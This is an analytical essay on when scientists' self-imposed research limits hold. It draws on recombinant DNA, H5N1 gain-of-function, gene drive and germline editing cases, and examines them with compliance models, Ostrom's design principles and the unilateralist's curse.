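# When Scientists' Self-Governance of Research Holds

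## What research self-governance is and when it counts as holding

Research self-governance means limits on research that researchers and their institutions set and enforce themselves, without a statute requiring them. Most of these limits are restraint norms, which are shared rules that researchers should not do certain experiments, or should do them only under stated safeguards. A moratorium goes further and halts a whole class of experiments, usually until some condition is met. Most past examples come from biology, and people who work on artificial intelligence now argue over limits for their own field, sometimes using biology as a model.

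Stephen Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* (2017) describes an early case from physics in detail. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep results on uranium fission from Germany. Frédéric Joliot in Paris published anyway, mainly because he feared that others would if he did not. When American physicists later asked the War Department to censor their work, it refused and told them to do it themselves, which they did through a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Maurer believes their silence helped push German scientists toward a much harder way of building a reactor.

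Under statutory regulation, by contrast, a legislature writes the rule, which binds even people who disagree with it. Many arrangements fall between this and self-governance. Congress passed none of the bills on recombinant DNA that members proposed in the 1970s. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists regulated themselves under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work and could withhold its money. Maurer calls this a "limited kind of self-governance", since the biologists were asking the government to regulate them. That seems fair for the guidelines but less so for the earlier halt, which the scientists imposed themselves. Government can also take control of these mixed arrangements. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk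 Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy the United States adopted in July 2026 as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy's text, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), sorts research by whether federal money may pay for it. An American virologist who holds back from such work today is following a government rule.

Industry self-regulation works through markets. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for fire safety, had power over manufacturers because insurers demanded its certificate and firms without one lost market share. Academic biologists have no customers in that sense and stand to lose grants, publications and reputation instead. Individual conscience, finally, binds only one person. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour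 virus into gut bacteria, after a colleague telephoned to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). His decision did not require anyone else to stop, though three years later he chaired the committee that asked everyone to do so.

### Four cases from biology

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave "sticky" ends, attach a fragment from another species, and let a bacterium copy the result. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so a strain with new and harmful genes might spread. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

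Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Literally, the term covers any mutation that confers a new ability, but the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that American policy has narrowed it to pathogens with pandemic potential. The term became common in the 2011 policy debate over two projects on H5N1 bird flu.

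A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of an organism's offspring. An ordinary gene copy has an even chance of reaching each one, so a gene that harms its carriers tends to die out. A gene drive raises those odds, often by copying itself onto the matching chromosome, and can spread through a wild population even if it somewhat harms the animals that carry it. Biologists hope to use this against malaria mosquitoes. A few escaped insects might be enough to start the spread.

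Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Some laboratories edit embryos for study and never implant them, and the dispute is over starting a pregnancy.

| Case | Who restrained what | When | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists deferred two types of experiment | July 1974 to February 1975; guidelines from 1976 | Open letter, conference, then NIH guidelines | No known breach of the deferral; work resumed under safeguards |
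| Gain-of-function research | Flu researchers paused work on making H5N1 spread more easily in mammals | January 2012 to January 2013 | Signed statement in *Nature* and *Science* | Pause lasted a year; government rules came later |
| Gene drives | Developers undertook to contain their organisms in the laboratory | From about 2015, no end date | Published recommendations, funders' principles | No reported release into the wild in the first ten years |
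| Germline editing | Scientists urged colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos | From 2015, no end date | Statements from scientific meetings | He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 |

### Three tests

One test of self-governance is whether the people who were able to break the norm complied with it. Only their compliance counts, and there may be very few of them. In Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*, Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both bird flu projects, put the number of research groups concerned at four or five. A clean record for the flu pause therefore covers only a handful of laboratories. The germline norm fails this test because He Jiankui was able to break it and did.

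One test of self-governance is whether the norm lasts as long as the concern behind it, so a norm can end and still pass if the concern has ended too. The recombinant DNA deferral gave way to supervised work after seven months, and within a few years experience had shown the dangers to be minimal. The flu pause does worse on this test. It was planned to last 60 days, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), but it ran for a year. It ended when 40 of its signatories supported resuming work in countries that had dealt with the safety questions, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). The United States had not yet finished its own guidelines, and it was still writing rules for such work in 2026.

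A weakness of this test is that someone has to decide when the concern is over, and under self-governance that tends to be the scientists. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on terms for resuming recombinant DNA work, treated restraint as a matter of technically defined risks and so shaped what forms of governance society could consider. The second test must also count outsiders' worries because, if this objection is right, a community could otherwise pass it by defining the concern narrowly enough.

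One test of whether self-governance holds is whether the norm reached everyone who could do the work. The 1974 letter addressed scientists throughout the world, and about 60 of the roughly 150 scientists at Asilomar came from outside the United States. A statement signed by one field's leading laboratories may reach everyone capable of the work in its first year but miss most of those who can do it ten years later, once the technique has become cheap.

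### Norms that nobody wanted to break

Full compliance with a norm can mean that the norm was strong or that it required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a board member who counts a school orchestra's wrong notes after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals, finds few, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may simply have switched to easier pieces. States choose treaties in much the same way, favoring ones that are easy to keep. In the paper's tariff model, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about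 37 percent.

The test of a norm, then, is how far its demands differed from what people would have done without it. The 1974 deferral looks fairly demanding by this measure. According to its text, several groups were already planning such experiments, and complying would mean postponing or perhaps abandoning worthwhile science. Laboratories gave up less when they announced a 60-day pause with their main papers already on their way into print. Ten years without a gene drive release would prove little if no laboratory had one ready to release.

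### The compliance inequality

A simple sum helps to keep these things apart. A self-interested researcher complies with a norm when

p × L > B

where p is the chance of detection, L the loss if caught and B the benefit of breaking the norm. The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and punishment* (1968). Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the arithmetic: a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), with Y the gain and f the fine. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the offender, this reduces to Y − pf, and the offence stops paying once pf exceeds Y. Replacing f with L and Y with B gives the inequality.

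For example, if breaking a norm brings a benefit B of 4 and, with probability p, a loss L of 10, the norm holds at p = 0.9 because the expected loss of 9 exceeds the benefit. It fails at p = 0.2, where the expected loss is only 2. The tipping point is p = B/L, here 0.4. A community at p = 0.2 would have to raise L above 20 or reduce B below 2 to restore compliance. Maurer reports a similar result for firms from the economist Carl Shapiro, that cheating on a quality standard is unprofitable if customers notice at once or if the long-run premium for honest firms is worth more than the one-off profit from cheating.

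In science, much of B is priority, the credit for being the first to make and report a discovery. A rule-breaker who wants that credit has to publish, which pushes p towards 1, but only after the experiment is over and any harm may already have happened. Someone who wants money or a weapon can keep the work secret.

This calculation leaves out a good deal, chiefly that some people comply because they think the norm is right. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey more because they regard the authorities as legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment. A term M could be added for the self-respect a researcher would lose by breaking a rule she believes in. She then complies when p × L + M > B, and in the failing example the norm holds if M is above 2. But nobody can observe M, and an outsider can't distinguish a high M from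 a low B.

The inequality also assumes that its terms are known, but Joliot did not know his. His expected gain from publishing depended on what he thought his rivals were about to do. Before he published in April 1939, he cited a rumour that an American group already had similar results, and Szilard cabled back that the rumour was false.

### Ostrom's conditions

The closest thing to a general theory of self-governance comes from the study of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many economists had assumed that people who share such a resource will ruin it unless a government or a private owner steps in. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared shared resources that had lasted for generations with others that had collapsed, looking for rules that distinguished them. She found no specific rules that did, so she looked for more general patterns and arrived at eight "design principles",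 as she recalls in her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009).

Three of them carry over to research most directly. Membership is clear, so that a person who holds back knows who else is supposed to be holding back. Members, or people answerable to them, monitor what others do. And sanctions are graduated: a first offence draws a light penalty, a serious one something heavier. (The other five are a fair match of costs to benefits, a say in the rules for those under them, cheap ways to settle disputes, a government that tolerates the arrangement, and, for large resources, organisation in layers.)

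Graduated sanctions puzzled Ostrom because the first penalty was often too small to change the offender's calculation, so by the inequality above it should have no effect. She explains that the penalty works by giving people information. The offender learns that others noticed, and everyone else learns that somebody is still watching. This matters to people who will keep a burdensome rule only while they believe that most others keep it.

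The principles have stood up well to testing. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded 91 studies and 77 cases, and for every principle they found at least twice as many cases in support as against. It is less clear whether the principles apply to laboratories. Maurer complains that Ostrom's examples were almost always preindustrial and rested on norms that vanished long ago. The light first penalty raises a harder problem, because it relies on the community being able to absorb a first offence. Neighbours lose some grass when a herder overgrazes once, but a single escaped virus could do far more harm.

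It is also unclear what the shared pasture is in this analogy, but it may be scientists' credibility. Fredrickson writes that public money for biology depends on scientists remaining credible. Any one laboratory can damage that credibility for all the others, so the analogy has some merit.

### How little four cases can prove

Ostrom compared many successes with many failures. With only four cases, a condition is more likely to match the outcomes by chance. Suppose that two of the four norms held and two failed, and that some condition was present in exactly two of them by chance. It would match the two successes one time in six, so anyone who tries ten such conditions should expect one or two perfect matches by luck.

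The cases are not independent either. Berg and David Baltimore both signed the 1974 letter and took part in the 2015 meeting at Napa, California, that discouraged germline editing. Within a single case, several causes also operate together. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported that when the flu researchers announced their pause, the heads of NIH and of its infectious disease institute said American agencies that conduct or fund such research would abide by it too. A year later, Fauci said the government had no moratorium. We can't tell from the record of compliance whether the laboratories stopped because they had promised each other or because their main funder had backed the promise.

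The choice of cases can also determine whether self-governance is judged to hold. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) observe that recent American experience with dangerous pathogens suggests scientists cannot regulate themselves, while four decades of the recombinant DNA guidelines suggest they can.

Four cases are still enough to refute a sweeping claim. One public breach, by He Jiankui, shows that a statement from eminent scientists is not sufficient by itself. Letters, dates and stated reasons can also provide evidence that a count of successes and failures cannot. For example, Joliot's worry that others would publish first is direct evidence of why he declined to join a restraint.

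## Small communities whose members can see one another

The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA work may have held because the field was tiny. On this explanation, the people who could do the experiments knew each other, traded materials and met often, so cheating would have been hard to hide. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that small numbers made a voluntary consensus easier to reach (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). The record mostly supports this explanation, although these biologists knew less about one another's work than it assumes.

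### From one experiment to a general halt

Janet Mertz, Berg's graduate student, planned the experiment that he postponed in 1971. She intended to join DNA from the tumour virus SV40 to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) so that *E. coli* would copy the virus's genes for study. In June she described the plan during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, objected strongly and telephoned Berg.

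Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked around, and some colleagues thought biologists should not take this step until they knew more. Mertz had meanwhile decided for herself not to go on, partly because genetic engineering itself made her uneasy, and she told Berg so (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg's laboratory made the hybrid DNA in a test tube that October, but nobody there put it into a cell.

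Two years later the problem had spread beyond one laboratory. Herbert Boyer's group in San Francisco had found an enzyme, EcoRI, that leaves sticky ends on any DNA it cuts. Early in 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join pieces of two plasmids and got bacteria to copy the product. Cohen wanted to keep this quiet until they had published, but Boyer mentioned it in June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting in New Hampshire. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. Fredrickson writes that on the last morning, those who had not yet left took about half an hour to vote for a letter to the National Academy of Sciences. A smaller majority agreed to publish it.

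In their letter, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that biologists could now make new kinds of viruses whose behaviour nobody could predict. They suggested that the Academy set up a committee, but did not ask anyone to stop the work. They enclosed a list of everyone who had attended the meeting, which was about the closest thing the field had to a membership list.

The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee, and he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. By then laboratories were writing to ask for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them were planning the tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, which shocked him. Berg later recalled Norton Zinder telling the meeting that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

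Eleven people signed the letter of July 1974, including four who had not been at the MIT meeting. Two of those four were Boyer, whose laboratory distributed the enzyme, and Cohen, whose laboratory distributed the most useful plasmid.

The committee drew its two deferred classes narrowly. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and the other signatories exempted combinations of antibiotic resistance that already existed on plasmids in nature. They also left a third kind of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, outside the halt, but wanted colleagues to weigh such experiments carefully because many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses. This let much research continue. David Hogness, one of the signatories, was cloning fruit-fly DNA that year. According to Grace, the committee kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

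### Did everyone comply?

Every account agrees that scientists observed the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine describes it as "universally observed" despite protests from many scientists, and Grace agrees. But these accounts may not be independent, because Berg, who had chaired the committee, used the same two words in a 2004 article that Grace cites. Nobody inspected laboratories or required them to report, so a group that quietly did a deferred experiment that autumn might have left no trace.

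Still, no breach has come to light in fifty years, and people in this field did not cover for one another. In early 1975 two of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors, John Morrow and Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors of the cloning method. Quarrels like that give people a motive to expose each other. The claim of full compliance is probably true, or very nearly true.

It is harder to say how many laboratories were complying, because nobody seems to have counted those that could do the work. The letter's signatories knew of "several groups" planning to do it, and the roughly 150 scientists at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 give a loose idea of how many people were leading the field. Berg told Grace decades later that EcoRI had made the technique so easy that a high school could have used it, and that every reagent was on sale. So perhaps a few dozen laboratories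 had the materials and the interest in 1974, and many more could have joined them within months.

### The argument from visibility

Set out in steps, the argument that smallness explains this compliance runs as follows:

1. Everyone in the field knew who could do the experiments.
2. These people needed enzymes and plasmids from one another.
3. They valued one another's good opinion.
4. So colleagues would have noticed a breach and punished it.

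In terms of the compliance inequality, a small field raises both p, the chance of detection, and L, the loss that follows.

Scientists in a small field may know who is able to do an experiment without knowing who is doing it. In the summer of 1973 Morrow, another of Berg's graduate students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria. Cohen's laboratory was down the hallway from Berg's. Yet Yi shows that Berg did not learn of the experiment until Morrow had finished it, and was quite upset because his own group lost the credit for cloning. Most of the field also did not learn until after Asilomar that Stanford had applied for a patent on the method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Neither the experiment nor the patent application violated any rule or agreement. But if Berg could miss the most important experiment of the year down the hallway, he could have missed a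 forbidden one in Europe.

Scientists could see one another's plans better through the exchange of materials than through publications, which appear only after the work is done. Morrow's experiment needed Boyer's enzyme, Cohen's plasmid and frog DNA purified by a Baltimore laboratory, and a scientist who writes to ask for a plasmid will often explain what it is for. Berg heard of the planned tumour-virus work this way, before anyone had done it.

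It is less clear whether suppliers could use this position to restrain anybody. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, had made hybrids of SV40 and a virus that infects the human respiratory tract, and in 1971 he was reluctant to send them to anyone who would not agree to precautions. James Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor, met him at a conference there and listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month. He then pressed his superiors for a rule, and senior scientists at his institute agreed that he should limit distribution, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010). Scientific courtesy required people to share what they had published, so a supplier acting alone was in a weak position, which the backing of an institution, or of a letter signed by Watson and ten others,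 made much stronger.

There is good evidence that these people cared about each other's opinion. One telephone call from a 31-year-old microbiologist made Berg reconsider an experiment he believed in. Cohen said after Asilomar that people with contrary views had been afraid to voice them there. That reflects badly on the conference, but one would expect it if disapproval carried real weight. Reputation doesn't explain everything, though. Mertz had the means to be the first person to clone a gene and gave up the chance largely on principle, which corresponds to the term M in the earlier inequality.

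The signatories set no penalty for breaking the deferral, and since no breach came to light, nobody knows what would have happened to anyone who broke it. Later experience gives only a hint. When a San Francisco laboratory broke the NIH guidelines during the race to clone insulin, others learned of it afterwards, through rumour.

The argument is therefore most convincing about reputation and the exchange of materials. Its weak point is the assumption that colleagues could observe one another's lab work.

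### How numbers matter

Suppose each laboratory complies with probability 0.99, whatever the others do. The probability that all of n laboratories comply is then

0.99ⁿ

If each laboratory independently has a 0.99 probability of complying, the probability that none breaches the rules is 0.82 for 20 laboratories, 0.22 for 150, and about 0.00004 for 1,000. The expected number of breaches rises from 0.2 among 20 laboratories to 10 among 1,000. Each of the 1,000 laboratories would need a 0.9998 probability of complying, or a 1 in 5,000 chance of a breach, for the group to do as well as the 20.

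The simple formula depends on the assumption that each laboratory acts the same way "whatever the others do", which was surely false in 1974. Laboratories read the same letter, and many drew money from the same agency. If, at the extreme, they all followed a single lead that failed one time in a hundred, the chance of full compliance would be 0.99 for any number of laboratories. A common cause, such as a shared funder or a convincing argument, can therefore protect a large field in a way that the formula leaves out.

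Dependence can also work against a norm. A scientist who expects rivals to cheat has less reason to wait, as Joliot reasoned in 1939. In a field of a thousand, members can rationally expect somebody to cheat. Each member's probability of complying may therefore fall below 0.99 as the field grows, in which case the formula is too optimistic.

The formula also gives every laboratory the same probability of complying. If nineteen laboratories are instead certain to comply and one complies with probability 0.8, the average is still 0.99, and the chance that all twenty comply is 0.80, hardly different from before. But someone can then find the doubtful laboratory and telephone it, as Pollack did. This may be the main practical advantage of a small field, since in a large one nobody knows whom to call.

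That advantage can disappear quickly, as it did with the gene-editing method CRISPR, which uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. A handful of laboratories first used it on human cells around the start of 2013. By 2015 an ordinary molecular biology laboratory could order the plasmids by post and design the RNA on a computer, and thousands of laboratories could probably use the method. An order also revealed less than a letter to Cohen had, because the same plasmid could serve for work on cultured cells, mice or human embryos. Fewer groups could start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because that also took the skills of a fertility clinic, but it brought in fertility specialists who had no particular reason to know the molecular biologists.

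### The unilateralist's curse

The norm-breakers discussed so far knew they were cheating, but people who mean well can produce the same result. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their scenario, several people who all want what is best can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person honestly estimates whether the action would do good, and acts if the estimate is positive. Since one actor is enough, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and that member's estimate is, on average, too high.

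In a hypothetical case, an experiment has a true value of −1, and each laboratory's estimate of that value has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one laboratory then has about a 16 percent chance of judging the experiment worthwhile. The chance that at least one does so is 58 percent among five laboratories. Among twenty, it is 97 percent, even though none of them is selfish and most have judged correctly.

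Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the group would decide, for instance by consulting one another before acting, following a vote, or tempering their own enthusiasm. Berg's committee did something similar when it used its letter to replace many private judgments about safety with one public judgment and promised a meeting to revise it.

Discussion helps less when people's errors are biased in the same direction, as they probably were here. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed colleagues who thought their own experiments were safe but had doubts about other people's. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. If everyone in a group wants to do the experiments, their pooled estimates can still be too optimistic. A small community of insiders is more prone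 to this error than a mixed one.

Deferring to the group can also delay safe research, because the optimist is sometimes right. The optimists were largely right about the danger of recombinant DNA, and overruling them delayed research by some months. That delay seems reasonable given what anyone knew in 1974, but a decade-long halt would have been harder to justify.

### How far the case reaches

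The halt lasted only seven months, and arguably almost any group can comply for that long. The chance that every laboratory complies falls as a halt gets longer, just as it falls when there are more laboratories. If each laboratory has a 0.99 chance of holding out for seven months, and this stays constant, the probability that twenty laboratories all hold out for seven years is only 0.09. The signatories did accept something more open-ended than they got. They named no end date, and those who complied did not know how long they would wait. Watson later remembered his gloom at not being able to tell whether the delay would be six months or several years. But nobody had to comply for years, so the moratorium is weak evidence about long halts, even in small fields.

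A related complaint is that everyone expected to resume the work. The committee had asked colleagues to wait "until" someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and had called for a meeting early the next year. A scientist loses much less by waiting than by giving up the work, particularly if rivals are waiting too. The scientists did comply, but their expectation of resuming suggests that B, the benefit of cheating, was modest, and that they might not have kept to a permanent ban. Grace thinks it is not clear that they would have shut down a large part of the field on a mere sense of moderate risk, given how much they wanted to continue the work and keep outside regulators away.

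The moratorium also did not restrain people who worked in secret for a state. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built up a huge hidden weapons programme, which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Its scientists later engineered dangerous bacteria to resist antibiotics, which is close to what Berg's committee had asked biologists not to do. Every step of the argument from visibility fails for this programme because outsiders did not know who was in it, it could make its own materials, and its members answered to their superiors, not Berg.

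The organisers of Asilomar left germ warfare off the agenda because, Berg explained, the participants felt they had no control over it. One working group did recommend an international treaty banning military uses. The geneticist George Church, who was not at the meeting, thinks deliberate misuse was the danger the scientists should have worried about. He may be right, but peer pressure among molecular biologists could only restrain people who cared about their standing in the field.

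## Limits agreed before anyone depends on the work

The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA work came early, when no company sold a product made that way and no patient was waiting for one. Researchers give up less if they agree on a limit before careers, companies or patients depend on the forbidden work, and less still if a safer method does the same job. Timing may therefore explain some of the compliance that the small number of researchers seems to explain.

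In the compliance inequality, a small field raises p and L, while an early agreement is made when B, the benefit of cheating, is still low. A permitted substitute also lowers B, because a cheat gains only the forbidden method's advantage over the substitute. New fields tend to be small, so the effect of agreeing early is hard to separate from the effect of small size. The 2012 pause in flu research helps a little to separate them, because the field was tiny but its groups already had grants, trained staff and finished papers.

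Gene drives are the best of the four cases for studying timing because biologists proposed limits before anyone had built the kind of drive that worried them.

### How a gene drive copies itself

Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014), in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, described how CRISPR could change those odds:

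1. A biologist inserts a stretch of DNA into one chromosome. It contains the gene for Cas9, the cutting enzyme, and the gene for a guide RNA that directs Cas9 to exactly that spot.
2. In an animal with one altered chromosome and one ordinary one, Cas9 cuts the ordinary one at the matching place.
3. The cell repairs the break using the altered chromosome as a template, and so copies the insert across.
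4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, and if this happens in the cells that make eggs or sperm, nearly all the offspring inherit it.

Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends back together instead. This usually leaves a small mutation that the guide doesn't match, so the drive can no longer copy itself onto that chromosome.

If copying succeeds in a fraction c of cases, an animal with one copy of the drive passes it to (1 + c)/2 of its offspring. For an ordinary gene c is 0 and the share is one half. In a large population that mates at random, and where the drive does no harm, a drive on a fraction q of chromosomes rises in the next generation to

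q + c × q × (1 − q)

An ordinary gene that starts on 1 percent of chromosomes stays at 1 percent. *The dawn of active genetics* (Gantz, 2016) reports a copying rate of 95 percent for the first CRISPR drive in flies. At that rate, a drive that starts at 1 percent reaches 7 percent after three generations, 25 percent after five and 98 percent after nine. Drives spread more slowly in real populations, because animals mate with their neighbours and drives usually reduce fitness somewhat. Esvelt and colleagues expected the spread to take several dozen generations.

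The copying rate also determines how much a drive can harm its carriers and still spread. Suppose carriers have 20 percent fewer offspring. A rare ordinary gene with that effect falls to 0.8 of its previous frequency each generation, but a rare drive grows by a factor of 1.95 × 0.8, or 1.56. The drive would still spread if it reduced carriers' offspring by any amount up to about 49 percent.

### A warning before the first one

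Austin Burt of Imperial College London proposed drives based on natural cutting enzymes more than a decade before 2014, but biologists found those enzymes very hard to redirect to new targets. Cas9 removed that obstacle. Esvelt and colleagues expected that many molecular biology laboratories would soon be able to build a drive, and they published in July 2014, when nobody had reported one that could spread through a wild population.

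They recommended two kinds of containment. Ecological containment means working where the species cannot survive or find mates, as with tropical mosquitoes in a cold city. Molecular containment means leaving out something the drive needs to work in wild animals, for instance by aiming it at a sequence that only laboratory animals carry. They also wanted anyone who built a standard drive to build a second one that could overwrite it, though they conceded that overwriting would not necessarily reverse ecological changes that had already happened. They thought it virtually certain that somebody would try the design in mosquitoes even if they did not publish it, but a critic could object that publishing it taught others to make what they were warning about.

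Within five months, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, at the University of California, San Diego, had done it in fruit flies. They wanted a quick way to put a mutation on both chromosomes of a pair, and a tool that does this in eggs and sperm is a gene drive. *The mutagenic chain reaction* (Gantz and Bier, 2015) describes a drive aimed at a gene on the X chromosome that gives flies their normal colour. A female turns yellow only if both her copies are broken. Gantz and Bier mated six yellow females, each with one normal parent, to normal males. Under ordinary inheritance, only the sons, half of the offspring, would be yellow, but an average of 97 percent were. One of the rare exceptions had a one-letter change at the cut site, the kind of faulty repair that blocks a drive.

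One person handled all the flies, in an insectary secure enough for disease-carrying mosquitoes. But the flies had no molecular containment, and fruit flies live almost everywhere people do. If a few had escaped, the mutation might have spread. Gantz and Bier themselves called for a conference like Asilomar.

A joint statement followed in 2015, led by Esvelt and Bier, who came from the only two groups that had published work on CRISPR drives. According to the Wyss Institute's *Safeguarding Gene Drives*, the 26 signatories included every major group known to be working on them. Akbari, Bellen and colleagues wrote in *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* that they disagreed about which precautions were necessary, but they agreed unanimously on three recommendations. Biosafety authorities should assess the risk of escape before any work starts. Laboratories should use at least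 two strict forms of confinement whenever possible. They should also send other institutions DNA or instructions rather than live organisms that could spread a drive if they escaped on the way.

Two forms of confinement are required because they fail for different reasons. If a locked insectary and a molecular safeguard each fail independently one time in a thousand, both fail together one time in a million.

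### Cheap substitutes and an expensive promise

The signatories gave up little by accepting these terms. Geneticists who only wanted mutant flies could make them with ordinary CRISPR methods that create no drive. Those who wanted to study drives could use a split drive, which has the guide RNA at the target site and the Cas9 gene elsewhere in the genome. The guide RNA spreads only in animals that also inherit Cas9. Cas9 itself is inherited at the normal rate, so the drive dies down in the wild. In yeast, a split drive copied itself as efficiently as a complete one.

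The safer design, the split drive, could also be more convenient. *Assessment of a Split Homing Based Gene Drive for Efficient Knockout* (2019) describes how a San Diego team kept complete drives in a high-security insectary and split drives in plastic vials in a less secure one. The team also offered its split-drive flies to other laboratories, which the 2015 statement would have discouraged for a complete drive.

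Published papers suggest that researchers have kept to the safeguards. *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction in the Malaria Mosquito*, published by an Imperial College team in December 2015, reported that at least six doors separated the mosquitoes from the outside and that London's climate would kill any that got out. A Cornell team used a drive that cuts only a fluorescence gene, which wild flies lack (*Fitness effects of CRISPR endonucleases in Drosophila melanogaster populations*, 2022). In October 2025 another Imperial College paper, *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito*, repeated the 2015 containment statement almost word for word, and still called the safeguards "recent". Compliance at Imperial appears to have become routine. However, these are the laboratories' own accounts, and a laboratory that ignored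 the safeguards would be unlikely to report it.

By 2025 the field had grown well beyond the two groups of 2015 and included several mosquito programmes in Africa and a project on invasive rodents. Its small size therefore explains the later compliance less well than the first signatures. Both are explained by how little researchers had to give up to comply.

The 26 signatories agreed readily on confinement, which required them to give up almost nothing, but openness would have required more. Esvelt wanted gene drive researchers to tell the public about their work throughout its development, before publication. Scientists rarely do this because they fear losing priority and intellectual property, and four of the signatories declared that they were inventors on patent filings. In *Taking stock*, Roberts, Hackett and colleagues (2024) praise the field's record on sharing results, but they report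 that after years of talk about a registry of projects, people were still debating whether the field needed further transparency standards.

### From the laboratory to the field

Later gene drive agreements deal with releasing the organisms. Some campaigners wanted to stop the research altogether in 2016, but a call for a complete moratorium failed at that December's meeting of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty among governments, according to forum notes published by Wellcome (2017), a British research charity. A year later, 13 organisations that fund or support the work endorsed the five principles set out in *Principles for gene drive research* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2017). Funders should promote the public good, safety, transparency, consultation with affected communities, and training. Three more organisations signed later. The principles don't forbid a release,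 and their first stated aim was to help the research progress. They look more like an effort to keep the field respectable, and therefore open, than a limit on anybody.

The commitments for field trials are more specific. In *Core commitments for field trials of gene drive organisms*, Long, Alphey and colleagues (2020) pledged to show that a drive works in the laboratory before any release, obey national rules, work with the communities concerned, and monitor for unintended effects before, during and after a trial. UC San Diego (2020) counted twelve commitments. They cover how to run a trial and leave whether to hold one largely to regulators and communities.

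Governments also set conditions. In 2016 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity noted that their precautionary approach to synthetic biology could also apply to some gene drive organisms. Their 2018 decision calls on governments to consider releasing gene drive organisms, even experimentally, only after a case-by-case risk assessment, with measures to manage the risks and, "where appropriate", the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities. Campaigners had again wanted a moratorium, but Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that they hailed the decision as a landmark. At Yerevan in October 2026 the parties adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms (Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*).

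The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, adopted a policy on synthetic biology at its 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi. IUCN (2025) describes the policy as neutral on the technology and recommends precaution and case-by-case decisions. The resolution also calls for extra safeguards on releasing genetically modified wild organisms.

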